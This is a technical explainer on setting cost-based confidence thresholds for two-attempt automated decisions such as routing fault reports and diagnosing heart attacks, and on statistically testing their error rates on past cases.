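The threshold of 0.83 treats V as fixed at 41.4 minutes, but V usually falls as the first score rises. Take a report that scores 0.83 and will also move to either 0.95 or 0.45. For the scores to average 0.83, the chance of 0.95 must be 76%, so V is only 30.8 minutes. Waiting then costs 40.8 minutes and acting costs 51, so the program should still wait. If all reports moved to one of these two scores, the correct rule would be:

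| First score | Cheapest option when the delay costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.53 | Hand over now |
| 0.53 to 0.89 | Wait |
| 0.89 to 0.95 | Act now |

The first attempt may therefore need a lower limit as well as a threshold. A report scoring 0.5 has only a 10% chance of reaching 0.95, which is too low to justify the delay.

At Ericsson, however, the coordinators don't meet until 10:30, so handing over a report at night doesn't get it to a module any sooner. Handing over then costs w + h. Waiting for the second attempt is never worse than that, because the program can still hand the report over afterwards, so there is no longer a lower limit. If the delay cost is high enough, the first threshold can be lower than the last. With a delay cost of 60 minutes and the same kind of notes, the program should route reports at night if they score about 0.59 or higher, although it would need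 0.73 in the morning.

Reports with the same score can also differ in how likely they are to get a note. Suppose that another report scores 0.75 but may not get one. If no note arrives, the expected cost of routing the report in the morning is still 75 minutes, so the delay gains nothing. At a delay cost of 10 minutes, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a note is above 30%. The chance could be lower than that for a report filed on Friday evening but higher for an identical one filed on Monday evening.

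*Multi-Stage Classifier Design* proves the general rule that, if a mistake costs 1, the system should act when its confidence is greater than 1 minus the "cost-to-go". The cost-to-go is the cost of the next measurement plus the expected cost of everything after it, or (w + V)/e in the notation used here. It depends on all the information about the case so far, so the best threshold can differ from case to case.

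In *Primal-Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees*, Qiu, Zheng and Zhao (2026) compared a method that uses a case's full history to decide whether to continue with one that uses only its current probability. The methods did about equally well in two of three simulations. In the third, cases with the same probability could have different prospects, and the full-history method raised fewer false alarms, especially when there was little time to decide. A single threshold may therefore be good enough if cases with similar scores tend to develop in similar ways.

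To estimate V, a company can look at how similar cases developed. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) describes a system that does this for measurements that arrive over time. The system groups past cases by how they developed, works out which groups a new case resembles, and uses those groups to predict the cost of deciding at each later moment. Fault reports could be grouped by submitting site, severity and time of day. Setting a separate first threshold for each group would account for some of the variation between reports without requiring a prediction for each one.

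Simple confidence thresholds remain common in this field, although they don't explicitly account for the costs of errors and delay, as *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) points out. In the tests in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022), cost-based methods outperformed the usual confidence-based ones. When the cost of delay was low, always deciding late was a good strategy, though not the best. When it was very high, the systems had to decide early and made more mistakes.

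### Putting a cost on delay

The cost of delay is probably the hardest to estimate. The Ericsson manager who put the average gain from automatic routing at 12 hours per report told Borg and colleagues that it was hard to put a price on that time. She said the gain didn't matter for some reports and was "gold" for others, so w should depend on the report's urgency. To add the cost of delay to the other costs, the company has to decide how many minutes of an engineer's work it would give up to save an hour's delay.

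If the company counts the delay from waiting, it also has to count the delay from misrouting, because urgency makes both more harmful. Otherwise, it will overestimate how much urgent reports need quick decisions. Suppose the second attempt takes place five hours after the first, and misrouting a report delays it by 24 hours. If the company counts only the five hours, the program should stop waiting with the report at 0.75 once an hour's delay is worth about 7 minutes of work. If it also counts the 24 hours, for mistakes by both the program and the coordinators, the program should stop waiting only once an hour's delay is worth about 16 minutes of work.

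### Different costs for different destinations

So far, every misrouted report has wasted the same amount of time, e. If that time depends on which department wrongly receives the report, each department j has its own e_j and its own last threshold, 1 − h/e_j. Suppose a mistake wastes 600 minutes at a low-level module, where reports tend to get stuck, but only 120 at a high-level module that would have received many of them anyway. With h at 81 minutes, the thresholds are about 0.87 and 0.33. This is another reason why one Ericsson manager could accept 50% when 98 or 99% was wanted for other modules.

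When costs differ this much, the cheapest destination may not be the most likely one. Take a report with a score of 0.60 for the low-level module and 0.38 for the high-level module:

- Sending it to the low-level module costs 0.40 × 600 = 240 minutes.
- Sending it to the high-level module costs 0.62 × 120 = 74 minutes.
- Handing it over costs 81 minutes.

The program should send it to the high-level module, even though that is probably the wrong module. The company would therefore have to calculate the expected cost for every department, instead of only comparing the highest score with a threshold. For the first attempt, it would use the destination with the lowest expected cost both for acting now and for calculating V.

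This approach minimises the company's total cost, but the people who bear the cost may not be the ones who benefit. Another Ericsson engineer told Borg and colleagues that tools were harder to introduce when one person had to spend 15 minutes to save someone else a full day. The formula counts that as a large gain. A team that bears most of the cost may still reasonably ask for a higher threshold or for extra staff to compensate.

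### When the system may make only one kind of decision

Some organisations let a system approve cases but never reject them. Suppose an insurer loses €200 when it pays a claim it should have rejected. Wrongly rejecting a valid claim costs €1,000 in complaints and lost customers, and a manual review costs €20. Let p be the probability that the claim is valid. At the last attempt, a system that can make both decisions should approve a claim if (1 − p) × 200 ≤ 20, so p must be at least 0.90. It should reject a claim if p × 1,000 ≤ 20, so p must be at most 0.02. If the insurer allows only automatic approvals, it keeps the 0.90 threshold and sends every other claim to a person.

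This restriction also makes waiting less useful. Take a claim with a probability of 0.50 and a missing document that will change it to either 0.99 or 0.01. If the probability rises to 0.99, the system approves the claim at an expected cost of €2. If it falls to 0.01, a system that can reject claims does so at an expected cost of €10, while one that can't pays €20 for a review. V is therefore €6 with rejections and €11 without them. If the delay costs €12, waiting costs €18 with rejections and €23 without them. An immediate review costs €20, so the system that can only approve should hand the claim over immediately.

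In a detection cascade, by contrast, any stage can dismiss a case but only the last can confirm one, according to *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*. This works well when positives are rare, because the early stages need few resources and remove most of the negatives. But each stage must miss very few positives, since a dismissed case gets no further attempt. An organisation that automates rejections would likewise need to make very few wrong ones.

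### When staff time is limited

The cost h is complete only if people have time for every case they receive. Otherwise, each extra case also delays or displaces another, and the company should add the cost of this to h. In the earlier example of a hundred reports, a misrouted report costs 60 minutes and manual routing costs 12. The best threshold is 0.8, which leaves 60 reports for the coordinators. If they have time for only 40, the program must also route the 20 reports with a score of 0.75, which raises the total cost from 960 to 1,020 minutes.

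Adding between 3 and 12 minutes to h gives the same result. Adding 3 minutes raises h to 15 and lowers the threshold to 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. With more than 12 minutes added, the program would also route the reports with a score of 0.60, which isn't necessary. The company can find the right amount by raising it when too many cases reach the coordinators and lowering it when they have time to spare.

Qiu and colleagues use such prices to keep within limits on monitoring costs and missed cases. While training their system, they repeatedly raise the price of monitoring if its average cost is above the limit, and the price of missed cases if the system misses too many. They prove that, under certain conditions, some pair of prices meets both limits exactly with the fewest possible false alarms. They didn't study limits on staff time, but the same principle applies.

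In a system with two attempts, a shortage of staff lowers both thresholds, but not equally. In the Ericsson example, adding 30 minutes to h lowers the last threshold from 0.73 to 0.63. The first threshold for the report at 0.75 falls less, from 0.83 to 0.79, because that report has only a 40% chance of reaching the coordinators after waiting. Waiting now saves 12 minutes on that report compared with routing it immediately, down from 24. But for reports that would otherwise go straight to a person, a shortage of staff makes a second attempt more valuable. If a report at 0.60 will get the same kind of note, waiting saves 19 minutes, up from 10.

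These savings depend on the notes, and pre-screeners may have less time to write them when staff are short. One of TRR's developers described some pre-screening meetings at Ericsson with 15 reports to discuss in ten minutes, and others with only three reports. If there was no time for a detailed discussion that a report needed, the pre-screeners had to postpone it until later in the day. On a busy morning, it would therefore be more important to spare the coordinators, but the program would have fewer notes to use. If the same engineers write the notes and handle the leftover cases, the company should include the time spent on notes in w.

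### Tests of multi-stage decisions

*Multi-Stage Classifier Design* compares a plain confidence threshold with a method that takes the later stage into account. For each training example, the method calculates what the later stages would have cost, rather than trying to predict V for new cases. It uses these costs to train two classifiers for each stage, one biased towards positive answers and the other towards negative ones. The system acts if the two agree and otherwise passes the case on. Training begins with the last stage, works back to the first and then forward again, and repeats this several times.

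The table shows what share of cases needed the second, more expensive measurement for the error rate to come close to that of a system that always used both.

| Data | Cases | Plain confidence threshold | Method that considers the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, with blood tests second | 810 | 60% | 45% |
| Colon polyps, with a detailed scan second | 310 | 75% | 50% |
| Hidden explosives, with a slow scanner second | 1,300 | 50% | 45% |

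The plain threshold did better at some other settings, and the datasets are small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule, because the more complex method trained its classifiers together, while the plain threshold method trained each one separately on all the cases.

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, explain why joint training might work better. Separately trained classifiers each learn from the full range of cases, but may later receive only a small part of it. They propose a way to train the classifiers together with the rule that passes cases on, and prove that minimising the method's training loss also leads to the lowest achievable total of errors and costs. A company that keeps a simple threshold could still apply this idea by giving more weight to cases left over from the first attempt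 when it trains the model for the second.

Foo and Chang looked at when waiting is worthwhile in four collections of medical data, each divided into three stages of information. Their system has no human fallback, so it must either treat a patient or not. It should treat a patient if the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than that of a missed case, which gives a threshold of

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

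With the cost of a false alarm set at 1 and that of a missed case at 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. For deaths in intensive care, the cost of a missed case is set at 10, so the threshold is about 9%. The stage costs are illustrative values for the effort, delay and discomfort of further tests. The table gives the average cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of all stages so far.

| Data | Patients or stays | Stage costs so far | Total at stage 1 | Total at stage 2 | Total at stage 3 |
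|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.154 | 0.152 | **0.116** |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.486 | **0.444** | 0.476 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0, 0.01, 0.03 | **0.446** | 0.447 | 0.478 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 2,359 | 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.921 | **0.846** |

The heart disease data show why better predictions don't always justify waiting. Stage 2 adds an exercise test, and stage 3 adds imaging and other detailed examinations. Stage 3 clearly improved the model's ability to separate patients with heart disease from those without it, raising the AUC from 0.861 to 0.898. But it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by only 0.008, while the examinations cost another 0.04. Stage 2 remained preferable until the exercise test cost more than about 0.06.

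The diabetes result is nearly a tie. Stage 2 reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 0.009 but cost 0.01, so a slightly cheaper test would have made stage 2 worthwhile.

The intensive care result has a more serious problem. About 8.6% of the patients died, so a system that never raised an alarm would have an average cost of 0.086 × 10 = 0.86. The models at the first two stages did worse than this because their scores were far too high, so comparing them with a threshold calculated from costs flagged almost everyone. Even at stage 3, the total was only 0.014 lower than with no alarms. Foo and Chang attribute the large improvement at that stage to details such as age and type of unit, but recalibrating the scores might have achieved much of it earlier.

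Foo and Chang also chose one stage for all patients in each collection. This tests whether waiting is worthwhile on average, but not whether a system can identify the patients for whom it is worthwhile. Even for heart disease, the last examinations might have been worthwhile for patients close to the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues made this decision separately for each case, using glucose measurements from a study of 201 older adults with type 1 diabetes. Their system received a new measurement every five minutes for up to an hour and had to predict whether glucose would fall dangerously low in the half hour after that. When required to detect 95% of these episodes, it correctly gave no warning in about 80% of the other cases and decided, on average, 18 minutes before the end of the hour. A system that always decided at the same time needed the full hour to do as well. Qiu and colleagues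 avoided splitting an episode's measurements between the training and test data, but they don't mention doing the same for each person's measurements, so the system might do worse with new patients.

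## Testing the thresholds on past cases

Thresholds calculated from costs are reliable only if the scores and estimates behind them are accurate. The company can test the thresholds in a snapshot replay before the system acts on anything. A threshold that looks safe in the replay can still let through too many mistakes. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the measured error rate may be far from the true one. A company that tries many thresholds also tends to pick one whose measured error rate was low by chance.

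### How many cases a test needs

If a program acts on 59 past cases and gets all of them right, its true error rate could still be almost 5%. If the error rate is b, the chance of no errors in 59 cases is (1 − b)^59, which is about 5% when b is 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 cases without an error.

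When some of the cases are wrong, the company needs a longer formula, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. If k of m cases are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of b that solves

sum of C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) for j from 0 to k = 0.05

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left-hand side is the chance of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The table shows how many cases the system must have acted on for 95% confidence.

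| To show that the error rate is below | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only cases the system acts on count towards these numbers. At 20% coverage, a company needs about 1,500 past cases to get 299 that the system would have acted on. If each department has its own threshold, each threshold needs its own test. For evidence that TRR misroutes fewer than 1% of the reports it sends to a particular module, Ericsson would need about 300 reports that TRR had routed to that module without a mistake.

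The earlier example of a hundred reports is much too small for such a test. At a threshold of 0.9, the program got one of 20 reports wrong, or 5%, but the upper limit on its error rate is 22%. At 0.8, it got four of 40 wrong, or 10%, with an upper limit of 21%. These hundred reports therefore don't show that the higher threshold is safer.

Some researchers use simpler formulas that need more cases. Abdaljalil and colleagues, for example, use Hoeffding's inequality to show that estimates of selective risk become unstable when a system acts on very few cases. The one-sided version of the inequality would need 600 cases without an error, instead of 59, to show that the error rate is below 5%.

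### Choosing among many thresholds

A program with a true error rate of 10% has a 12% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. If a company tests ten such programs on 20 different cases each, there is a 73% chance that at least one will look perfect. The effect is smaller for thresholds on the same program, because they share many cases (every report above 0.95 is also above 0.9), but the best-looking threshold is still likely to have benefited from luck. Allowing two attempts also adds more options, since ten candidates for each threshold make a hundred pairs.

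Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, limits how many thresholds it tries. It sorts the past cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit on the error rate is low enough, it tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 steps. It divides the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion equally among the steps, so each threshold has to pass a stricter test.

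One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an error limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence. After choosing the threshold on about 5,000 photographs, the system acted on 78.6% of another 5,000 and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, it acted on only 21% of photographs, even with a limit of 2%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a more general approach, which starts by assuming that every candidate threshold is unsafe. A threshold passes only if it made so few errors that this would be very unlikely at an error rate above the limit. Take the program from the example, now with 1,000 reports in the same proportions and a limit of 15% errors:

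| Threshold | Reports acted on | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 40 | About 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 90 | About 53% |

The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. Here each threshold's p-value has to be below 1.7%, so 0.9 and 0.8 pass. The company can then choose 0.8 for its higher coverage without weakening the guarantee. The threshold of 0.7 fails although its measured error rate is exactly 15%, because a program with a true rate slightly above 15% could easily have done as well.

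The correction requires fewer extra cases than one might expect. With ten thresholds, the number of cases without errors needed for a limit of 5% rises from 59 to 104. With a hundred pairs of thresholds, it rises to 149.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the correction. The company tests the thresholds from strict to lax and stops at the first failure. It must choose this order before looking at the results. The strictest threshold may have too few cases to pass. With a limit of 5%, a threshold with fewer than 59 cases fails even without errors, so starting there ends the test immediately. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 cases, but their limit was 15%, with 90% confidence. A company with a tighter limit should start at a threshold that has more cases.

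A company can also choose a single threshold on one part of its data and test it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers this as an alternative to the Bonferroni correction. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test, but the company doesn't have to correct for all the thresholds it tried beforehand.

### Guarantees that hold on average

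The methods described so far limit the chance that a company ends up with an unsafe threshold. Some newer methods are designed only to keep the error rate within the limit on average, across all the samples of past cases the company could have drawn. An unlucky sample can therefore still produce an unsafe threshold, as long as other samples produce error rates far enough below the limit to bring the average down.

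Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, propose a very simple rule of this kind. A threshold is acceptable if

number wrong + 1 ≤ limit × number acted on

With an error limit of 5%, 20 cases without an error are enough. The rule lets a system act on more cases than the exact binomial formula does. In a test of Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA quiz questions, also with a 5% limit, the rule kept 72% of the model's right answers and the binomial formula kept 62%. Measured error rates stayed below the limit on average over 500 random splits of the data.

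A simple example contradicts Wang and colleagues' proof that the rule works for samples of any size. Suppose 6% of a program's answers are wrong and its scores are unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. Every threshold then has an error rate of 6%. But in 29% of samples, the 20 highest-scoring cases contain no errors, so the rule accepts a threshold as meeting a 5% limit.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type only for very large samples. For smaller ones, it recommends checking the guarantee by repeatedly splitting the data and counting how often the error rate exceeds the limit. The difficulty is that a higher threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with this by also measuring how stable the choice of threshold is. For a company with a few hundred cases,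 the binomial formula is the safer choice.

### When the earliest decisions are the worst

A system can have an acceptable error rate over all cases but a much higher one among the cases it decides first. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in classifiers that receive information step by step and stop as soon as their confidence passes a threshold. It measures the accuracy gap, the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong by stopping early but would have got right with all the information.

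They first used Learn then Test to find one threshold that kept the overall gap below 10% with 99% confidence. This method controls only the average gap, so a classifier can make many mistakes in its early decisions if it makes few in its late ones.

Their second method requires the gap to stay below 10% among all cases decided up to any given moment. It gives each step its own threshold and works as follows:

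1. Divide the past cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, set a threshold for each step in turn, starting with the earliest. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps the gap within 10% among all cases decided so far.
3. On the second part, test these thresholds in the opposite order. Begin with a system that may stop only at the last step, then allow it to stop one step earlier, and so on.
4. End at the first failure, and don't let the system stop at any step that hasn't passed.

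This order tests the earliest steps last, when few cases may be available. The table compares the two methods on five collections of measurements. Each gap is an average over 100 random splits.

| Data | Average method: earliest fifth of decisions | Average method: all decisions | Second method: earliest fifth | Second method: all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 17.1% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
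| ElectricDevices | 11.7% | 7.9% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| PenDigits | 8.6% | 8.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Tiselac | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| WalkingSittingStanding | 0.4% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

On Crop, the gap among the earliest fifth of decisions was twice the overall gap. On WalkingSittingStanding, though, the average method made hardly any avoidable mistakes among the earliest decisions.

The stricter requirement sometimes causes long delays. Ringel and colleagues also had a language model answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, given in ten parts. With the average method, the model stopped after an average of 48% of the text, but the gap among its early answers tended to exceed the 10% limit. With the second method, the gap stayed within the limit, but the model read 83% of the text. On Crop, however, the second method was safer and faster, needing 45% of the measurements instead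 of 58%. Ringel and colleagues attribute such gains to using a separate threshold for each step.

The accuracy gap leaves out cases that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. On the Crop dataset, the classifier was right only 67% of the time even with all the measurements. The classifiers also had to answer every case by the last step, with no fallback. A company that routes fault reports should therefore apply the idea to selective risk, which counts every wrong action.

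### Testing each attempt separately

In the example, the program routes 40 of a hundred reports on the first attempt and 20 on the second, with 6 errors in total. Here are two other programs that route the same number of reports, with 8 errors each:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program C | 8 of 40 wrong (20%) | 0 of 20 wrong (0%) | 8 of 60 wrong (13%) |
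| Program D | 2 of 40 wrong (5%) | 6 of 20 wrong (30%) | 8 of 60 wrong (13%) |

Programs C and D each have a combined error rate below 15%. Program C needs a higher first threshold, so that more reports wait for a note. Program D needs a higher second threshold, or perhaps no second attempt. A company that knows only the combined rate can't tell which change to make.

Program C would fail Ringel and colleagues' requirement, because its error rate is already 20% after the first attempt. Program D would pass, with a rate of 5% after the first attempt and 13% after both. The researchers say controlling the gap at each moment would require unrealistic assumptions. With only two attempts, however, a company can apply the binomial formula to the second attempt by itself if it has enough cases. To have 95% confidence in both results together, it can allow each test a 2.5% chance of a wrong conclusion.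 With a 5% limit on the error rate, each attempt then needs 72 cases without an error.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the published method closest to this design, controls only the combined error rate. A language model answers a question from memory and, if it is too uncertain, answers again with retrieved documents. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The method tests pairs of thresholds together. When a pair passes, its share of the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion goes to neighbouring pairs with higher coverage, which makes those easier to accept. With a small Llama model and a limit of 15% errors on TriviaQA, the second attempt raised coverage from 51% to 77%, and 13.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

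On another set of questions, SQuAD v2, the same model had no acceptable threshold for answering from memory alone at limits of 11 to 14%, but it had acceptable pairs of thresholds at each of these limits. Jia and colleagues see this as an advantage of testing the thresholds together. The disadvantage is that good second answers can make up for bad first ones, as long as the combined rate stays within the limit.

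Separate tests can also mislead if they use the wrong cases. Wang and colleagues set thresholds for two language models independently, with the same limit for each, and passed questions to the second model when the first was uncertain. The combined system exceeded that limit. A likely reason is that the second model's threshold was based on all the questions, not just those the first model passed on. This mistake can make a test unreliable, just as it does calibration.

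*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage its own limit and tests it by running the whole sequence on a separate set of past cases. In one test with three language models, the total was 18.2%, below the limit of 25%, but the method rejected the whole system because the third stage reached 3.12%, above its own limit of 3.07%.

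These percentages are shares of all cases, so that they add up to the total, but they can make a small stage look better than it is. In Sun and colleagues' example, a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, which adds only 2% to the total although the stage's selective risk is 20%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that selective risk is harder to limit because the number of accepted cases also varies by chance. But selective risk is what matters to an engineer who receives a report from the second attempt.

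Passing such a test doesn't show that using several stages is worthwhile. On all three of Sun and colleagues' question sets, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the approved sequence.

### Splitting the data by time

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which uses Learn then Test to decide when a reasoning model should stop, makes this precise by assuming that past and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Fault reports can violate both parts of that assumption. A new product or a reorganisation changes the distribution. If one software fault leads to ten nearly identical reports, they aren't independent, and 59 correct routings might represent only a handful of different faults.

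Geifman and El-Yaniv, Jia and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all divided their data at random. This shows how a method performs when the assumption holds, but not what happens when later cases are different. A company can get a more realistic test by splitting its data by time:

1. Train and recalibrate the model on the oldest cases.
2. Choose both thresholds on newer cases.
3. Fix the model, the thresholds and the time of the second attempt.
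4. Test the complete system once on the newest cases, and keep reports about the same fault out of both the second and third groups at once.
5. Report coverage and selective risk for each attempt, with intervals.

If the newest group contained 1,000 reports and the results matched the original example, the report would look like this, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
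|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 40% (37 to 43%) | 40 of 400 | 10% (7 to 13%) |
| Second attempt | 20% (18 to 23%) | 20 of 200 | 10% (6 to 15%) |
| Both attempts | 60% (57 to 63%) | 60 of 600 | 10% (8 to 13%) |

If the system fails the test, the company shouldn't keep adjusting the thresholds until it passes on the same cases, because that would again favour thresholds that do well by luck. It needs newer cases for another test. Even a successful test covers only the period its cases came from. Jia and colleagues warn that thresholds may need updating if the questions, the documents or the model change substantially.

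### Running in shadow mode

The next step is shadow mode, in which the system scores live cases at both attempts and records what it would have done, while people handle every case as before. The live test of COMPOSER-LLM ran in shadow mode, so nurses never saw its alarms.

Shadow mode can reveal practical problems that a replay misses. For example, the database may show that an engineer wrote a note at 7:50, but the note may not reach the program until after the second attempt at 8:00. In shadow mode, the company should therefore save the text that the program received at each attempt, in addition to what it records in a replay.

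In shadow mode, the coordinators handling the cases shouldn't see the program's answers. If they follow its suggestions, their decisions will agree with it more often, and the program will look more accurate than it is. But with the answers hidden, shadow mode, like a replay, can't show how people will react to the system.

The second attempt usually determines how long the test has to last. If it acts on 20% of all reports and gets 10% of those wrong, the company needs about 160 such cases, or about 800 new reports, to show that the error rate is below 15%. If the company changes a threshold during the test because of the results, it should start counting again.

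The test also has to wait until the right answers are known. Reports that engineers resolve quickly are probably easier than average, so an early count may understate the error rate. Suppose the second attempt would have routed 200 reports. Engineers have resolved 180 of them and found that 18 would have been routed wrongly. The final error rate for all 200 will be between 9% and 19%, depending on the other 20.

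## Running the second attempt on the leftover cases

In live use, the second attempt gets only the cases the first couldn't settle. These tend to be harder than average, so a threshold that worked well on the first attempt may let through more mistakes on the second. Unusually detailed figures on this exist for a model for diagnosing heart attacks, whose developers published how many patients it got right and wrong after each of two blood tests.

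### The same thresholds on a second blood test

*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDE-ACS, which estimates the probability that an emergency patient is having a heart attack. It combines details such as age, heart rate and the time since symptoms began with the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Troponin takes time to rise, so a second test can reveal a heart attack that the first one missed.

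The score runs from 0 to 100 and corresponds to the percentage probability of a heart attack. A patient who scores below 3 has a low probability and may be able to go home. A patient who scores 61 or above has a high probability and probably needs treatment. For scores from 3 to 60, CoDE-ACS abstains and recommends another blood test. It then calculates a new score from both results and applies the same two thresholds.

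The researchers tried this on 10,286 patients from seven earlier studies, of whom 1,299 had a heart attack. The table uses the counts in Doudesis and colleagues' supplement, and the middle column is the total minus the first attempt.

| | First attempt | Added by second attempt | Both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as low probability | 6,265 | 1,172 | 7,437 |
| No heart attack among these | 6,238 (99.6%) | 1,167 (99.6%) | 7,405 (99.6%) |
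| Classed as high probability | 1,052 | 490 | 1,542 |
| Heart attack among these | 794 (75.5%) | 305 (62.2%) | 1,099 (71.3%) |

The first attempt settled 71% of the patients, 61% as low probability and 10% as high. The second settled 56% of the rest. It added 490 patients to the high group, of whom only 305 (62%) had a heart attack, and this lowered the group's overall precision from 75.5% to 71.3%.

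The first attempt left 2,969 patients undecided, and the second reached a decision for 1,662 of them. That leaves 1,307, but the paper gives 1,342. Using 1,342 would bring the total to 10,321 patients, 35 more than the study had, so 1,307 is probably right.

The first attempt misclassified 285 of the 7,317 patients it settled, a selective risk of 3.9% if both kinds of error count equally. The second misclassified 190 of 1,662, or 11.4%. The combined selective risk is 5.3%, closer to the first figure because the first attempt settled more than four times as many patients. In a real hospital the errors wouldn't count equally, since sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is much more dangerous than admitting a patient who isn't having one.

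### Why precision fell in only one group

The first attempt had already classified the clearest heart attacks. Of the 1,052 patients it classed as high probability, 80% of the 767 who scored 75 or more had a heart attack, compared with 64% of the 285 who scored between 61 and 74. If most of the patients added by the second attempt also scored just above the threshold, a precision of 62% is about what one would expect. The supplement doesn't give their second scores, so it is also possible that the second model overestimated the risk for leftover patients in particular.

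The low-probability group remained accurate, probably because a second blood test is better at ruling out a heart attack than at confirming one. A heart attack becomes very unlikely if troponin stays low, but troponin can rise for other reasons. Of the 185 patients whom the second attempt wrongly classed as high probability, 56 had a type 2 heart attack, in which another problem, such as anaemia, deprives the heart of oxygen. The study counted these as errors because CoDE-ACS is meant to find heart attacks caused by a blockage in an artery or stent.

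New information about a fault report can be just as one-sided. An engineer's note might almost rule out the radio department but leave several others possible. A company should therefore check the second attempt's precision for each department that receives enough reports.

A similar drop occurs without machine learning. Many hospitals use the 0/1-hour pathway, a standard procedure that applies fixed troponin limits on arrival and again an hour later. In 5,634 of the patients, this pathway was correct for 69% of those it classed as high probability on the first test, but only 51% of those it added on the second. For CoDE-ACS, the figures in the same patients were 73% and 57%.

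During development, among patients whose first troponin result was above normal, a score of 61 or more was right 80.1% of the time with the first result alone and 82.5% with both. These figures made reusing the threshold look safe, but the second one covered everyone with a second result, including patients whose cases the first score had already settled. This is the same mistake as calibrating the second attempt on all past reports instead of the leftover ones.

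A second attempt may be less accurate by design, because thresholds based on the consequences of each decision can be lower for the last attempt than for the first. The CoDE-ACS result is still concerning, because its 62% precision is barely above the 61% threshold. Unless nearly all the added patients scored 61 to 63, their scores were too high on average. A hospital that wanted 75% precision on both attempts would need a higher second threshold and would leave more patients undecided.

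Separate thresholds don't solve the problem if the scores are wrong. In *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave each of their two models its own thresholds, aiming for a precision of at least 70% in the high group. They evaluated the models on 1,915 patients at a hospital in Heidelberg whose data wasn't used in training. After two tests, precision was 62.9% and 22.9% of the patients were still undecided.

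The models' scores were too high for this hospital. By the study's estimate of the error, a 70% score from the second model corresponded to a real probability of roughly 49%. A simple correction for the average error made the scores well calibrated again. Champetier and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to recalibrate the models before using them.

### Patients who stay undecided

Cases the system couldn't classify can still be important. Among patients whom CoDE-ACS left undecided on the first test, 2.8% died of a heart condition within a year, compared with 0.3% in the low group and 4.2% in the high group. Their rate of death from any cause was even closer to the high group's, at 6.1% compared with 6.7%.

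Patients whose cases remain undecided after two tests are also at risk. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* (Chapman and Mills, 2020) discusses a review of 15 studies of the 0/1-hour pathway. Within a year, 8.1% of the patients with undecided cases had died or had a serious heart problem, compared with 10% of those with a high probability of a heart attack. *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* followed 961 patients with undecided cases. Doctors eventually diagnosed a heart attack in 7.2% of them, and 5.1% died within a year.

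Patients whose cases are still undecided after the second test also take up a lot of a hospital's time. In *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome*, a study of about 500 patients in Asia, half were in this group, and they had the longest typical stay.

Fault reports may not follow the same pattern. A report of a trivial fault can be hard to route because it is poorly written. But a fault that involves several modules may be both serious and hard to route, so a company should check how urgent its past leftover reports were before it lets new ones wait.

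### No trial of CoDE-ACS yet

All the CoDE-ACS results come from past patients whose doctors didn't use the model. They show how it would have classified those patients, but not whether using it would have helped them. MDedge reported in 2023 that a randomised trial would compare the model with ordinary troponin limits, with results due in 2024. None appear to have come out yet.

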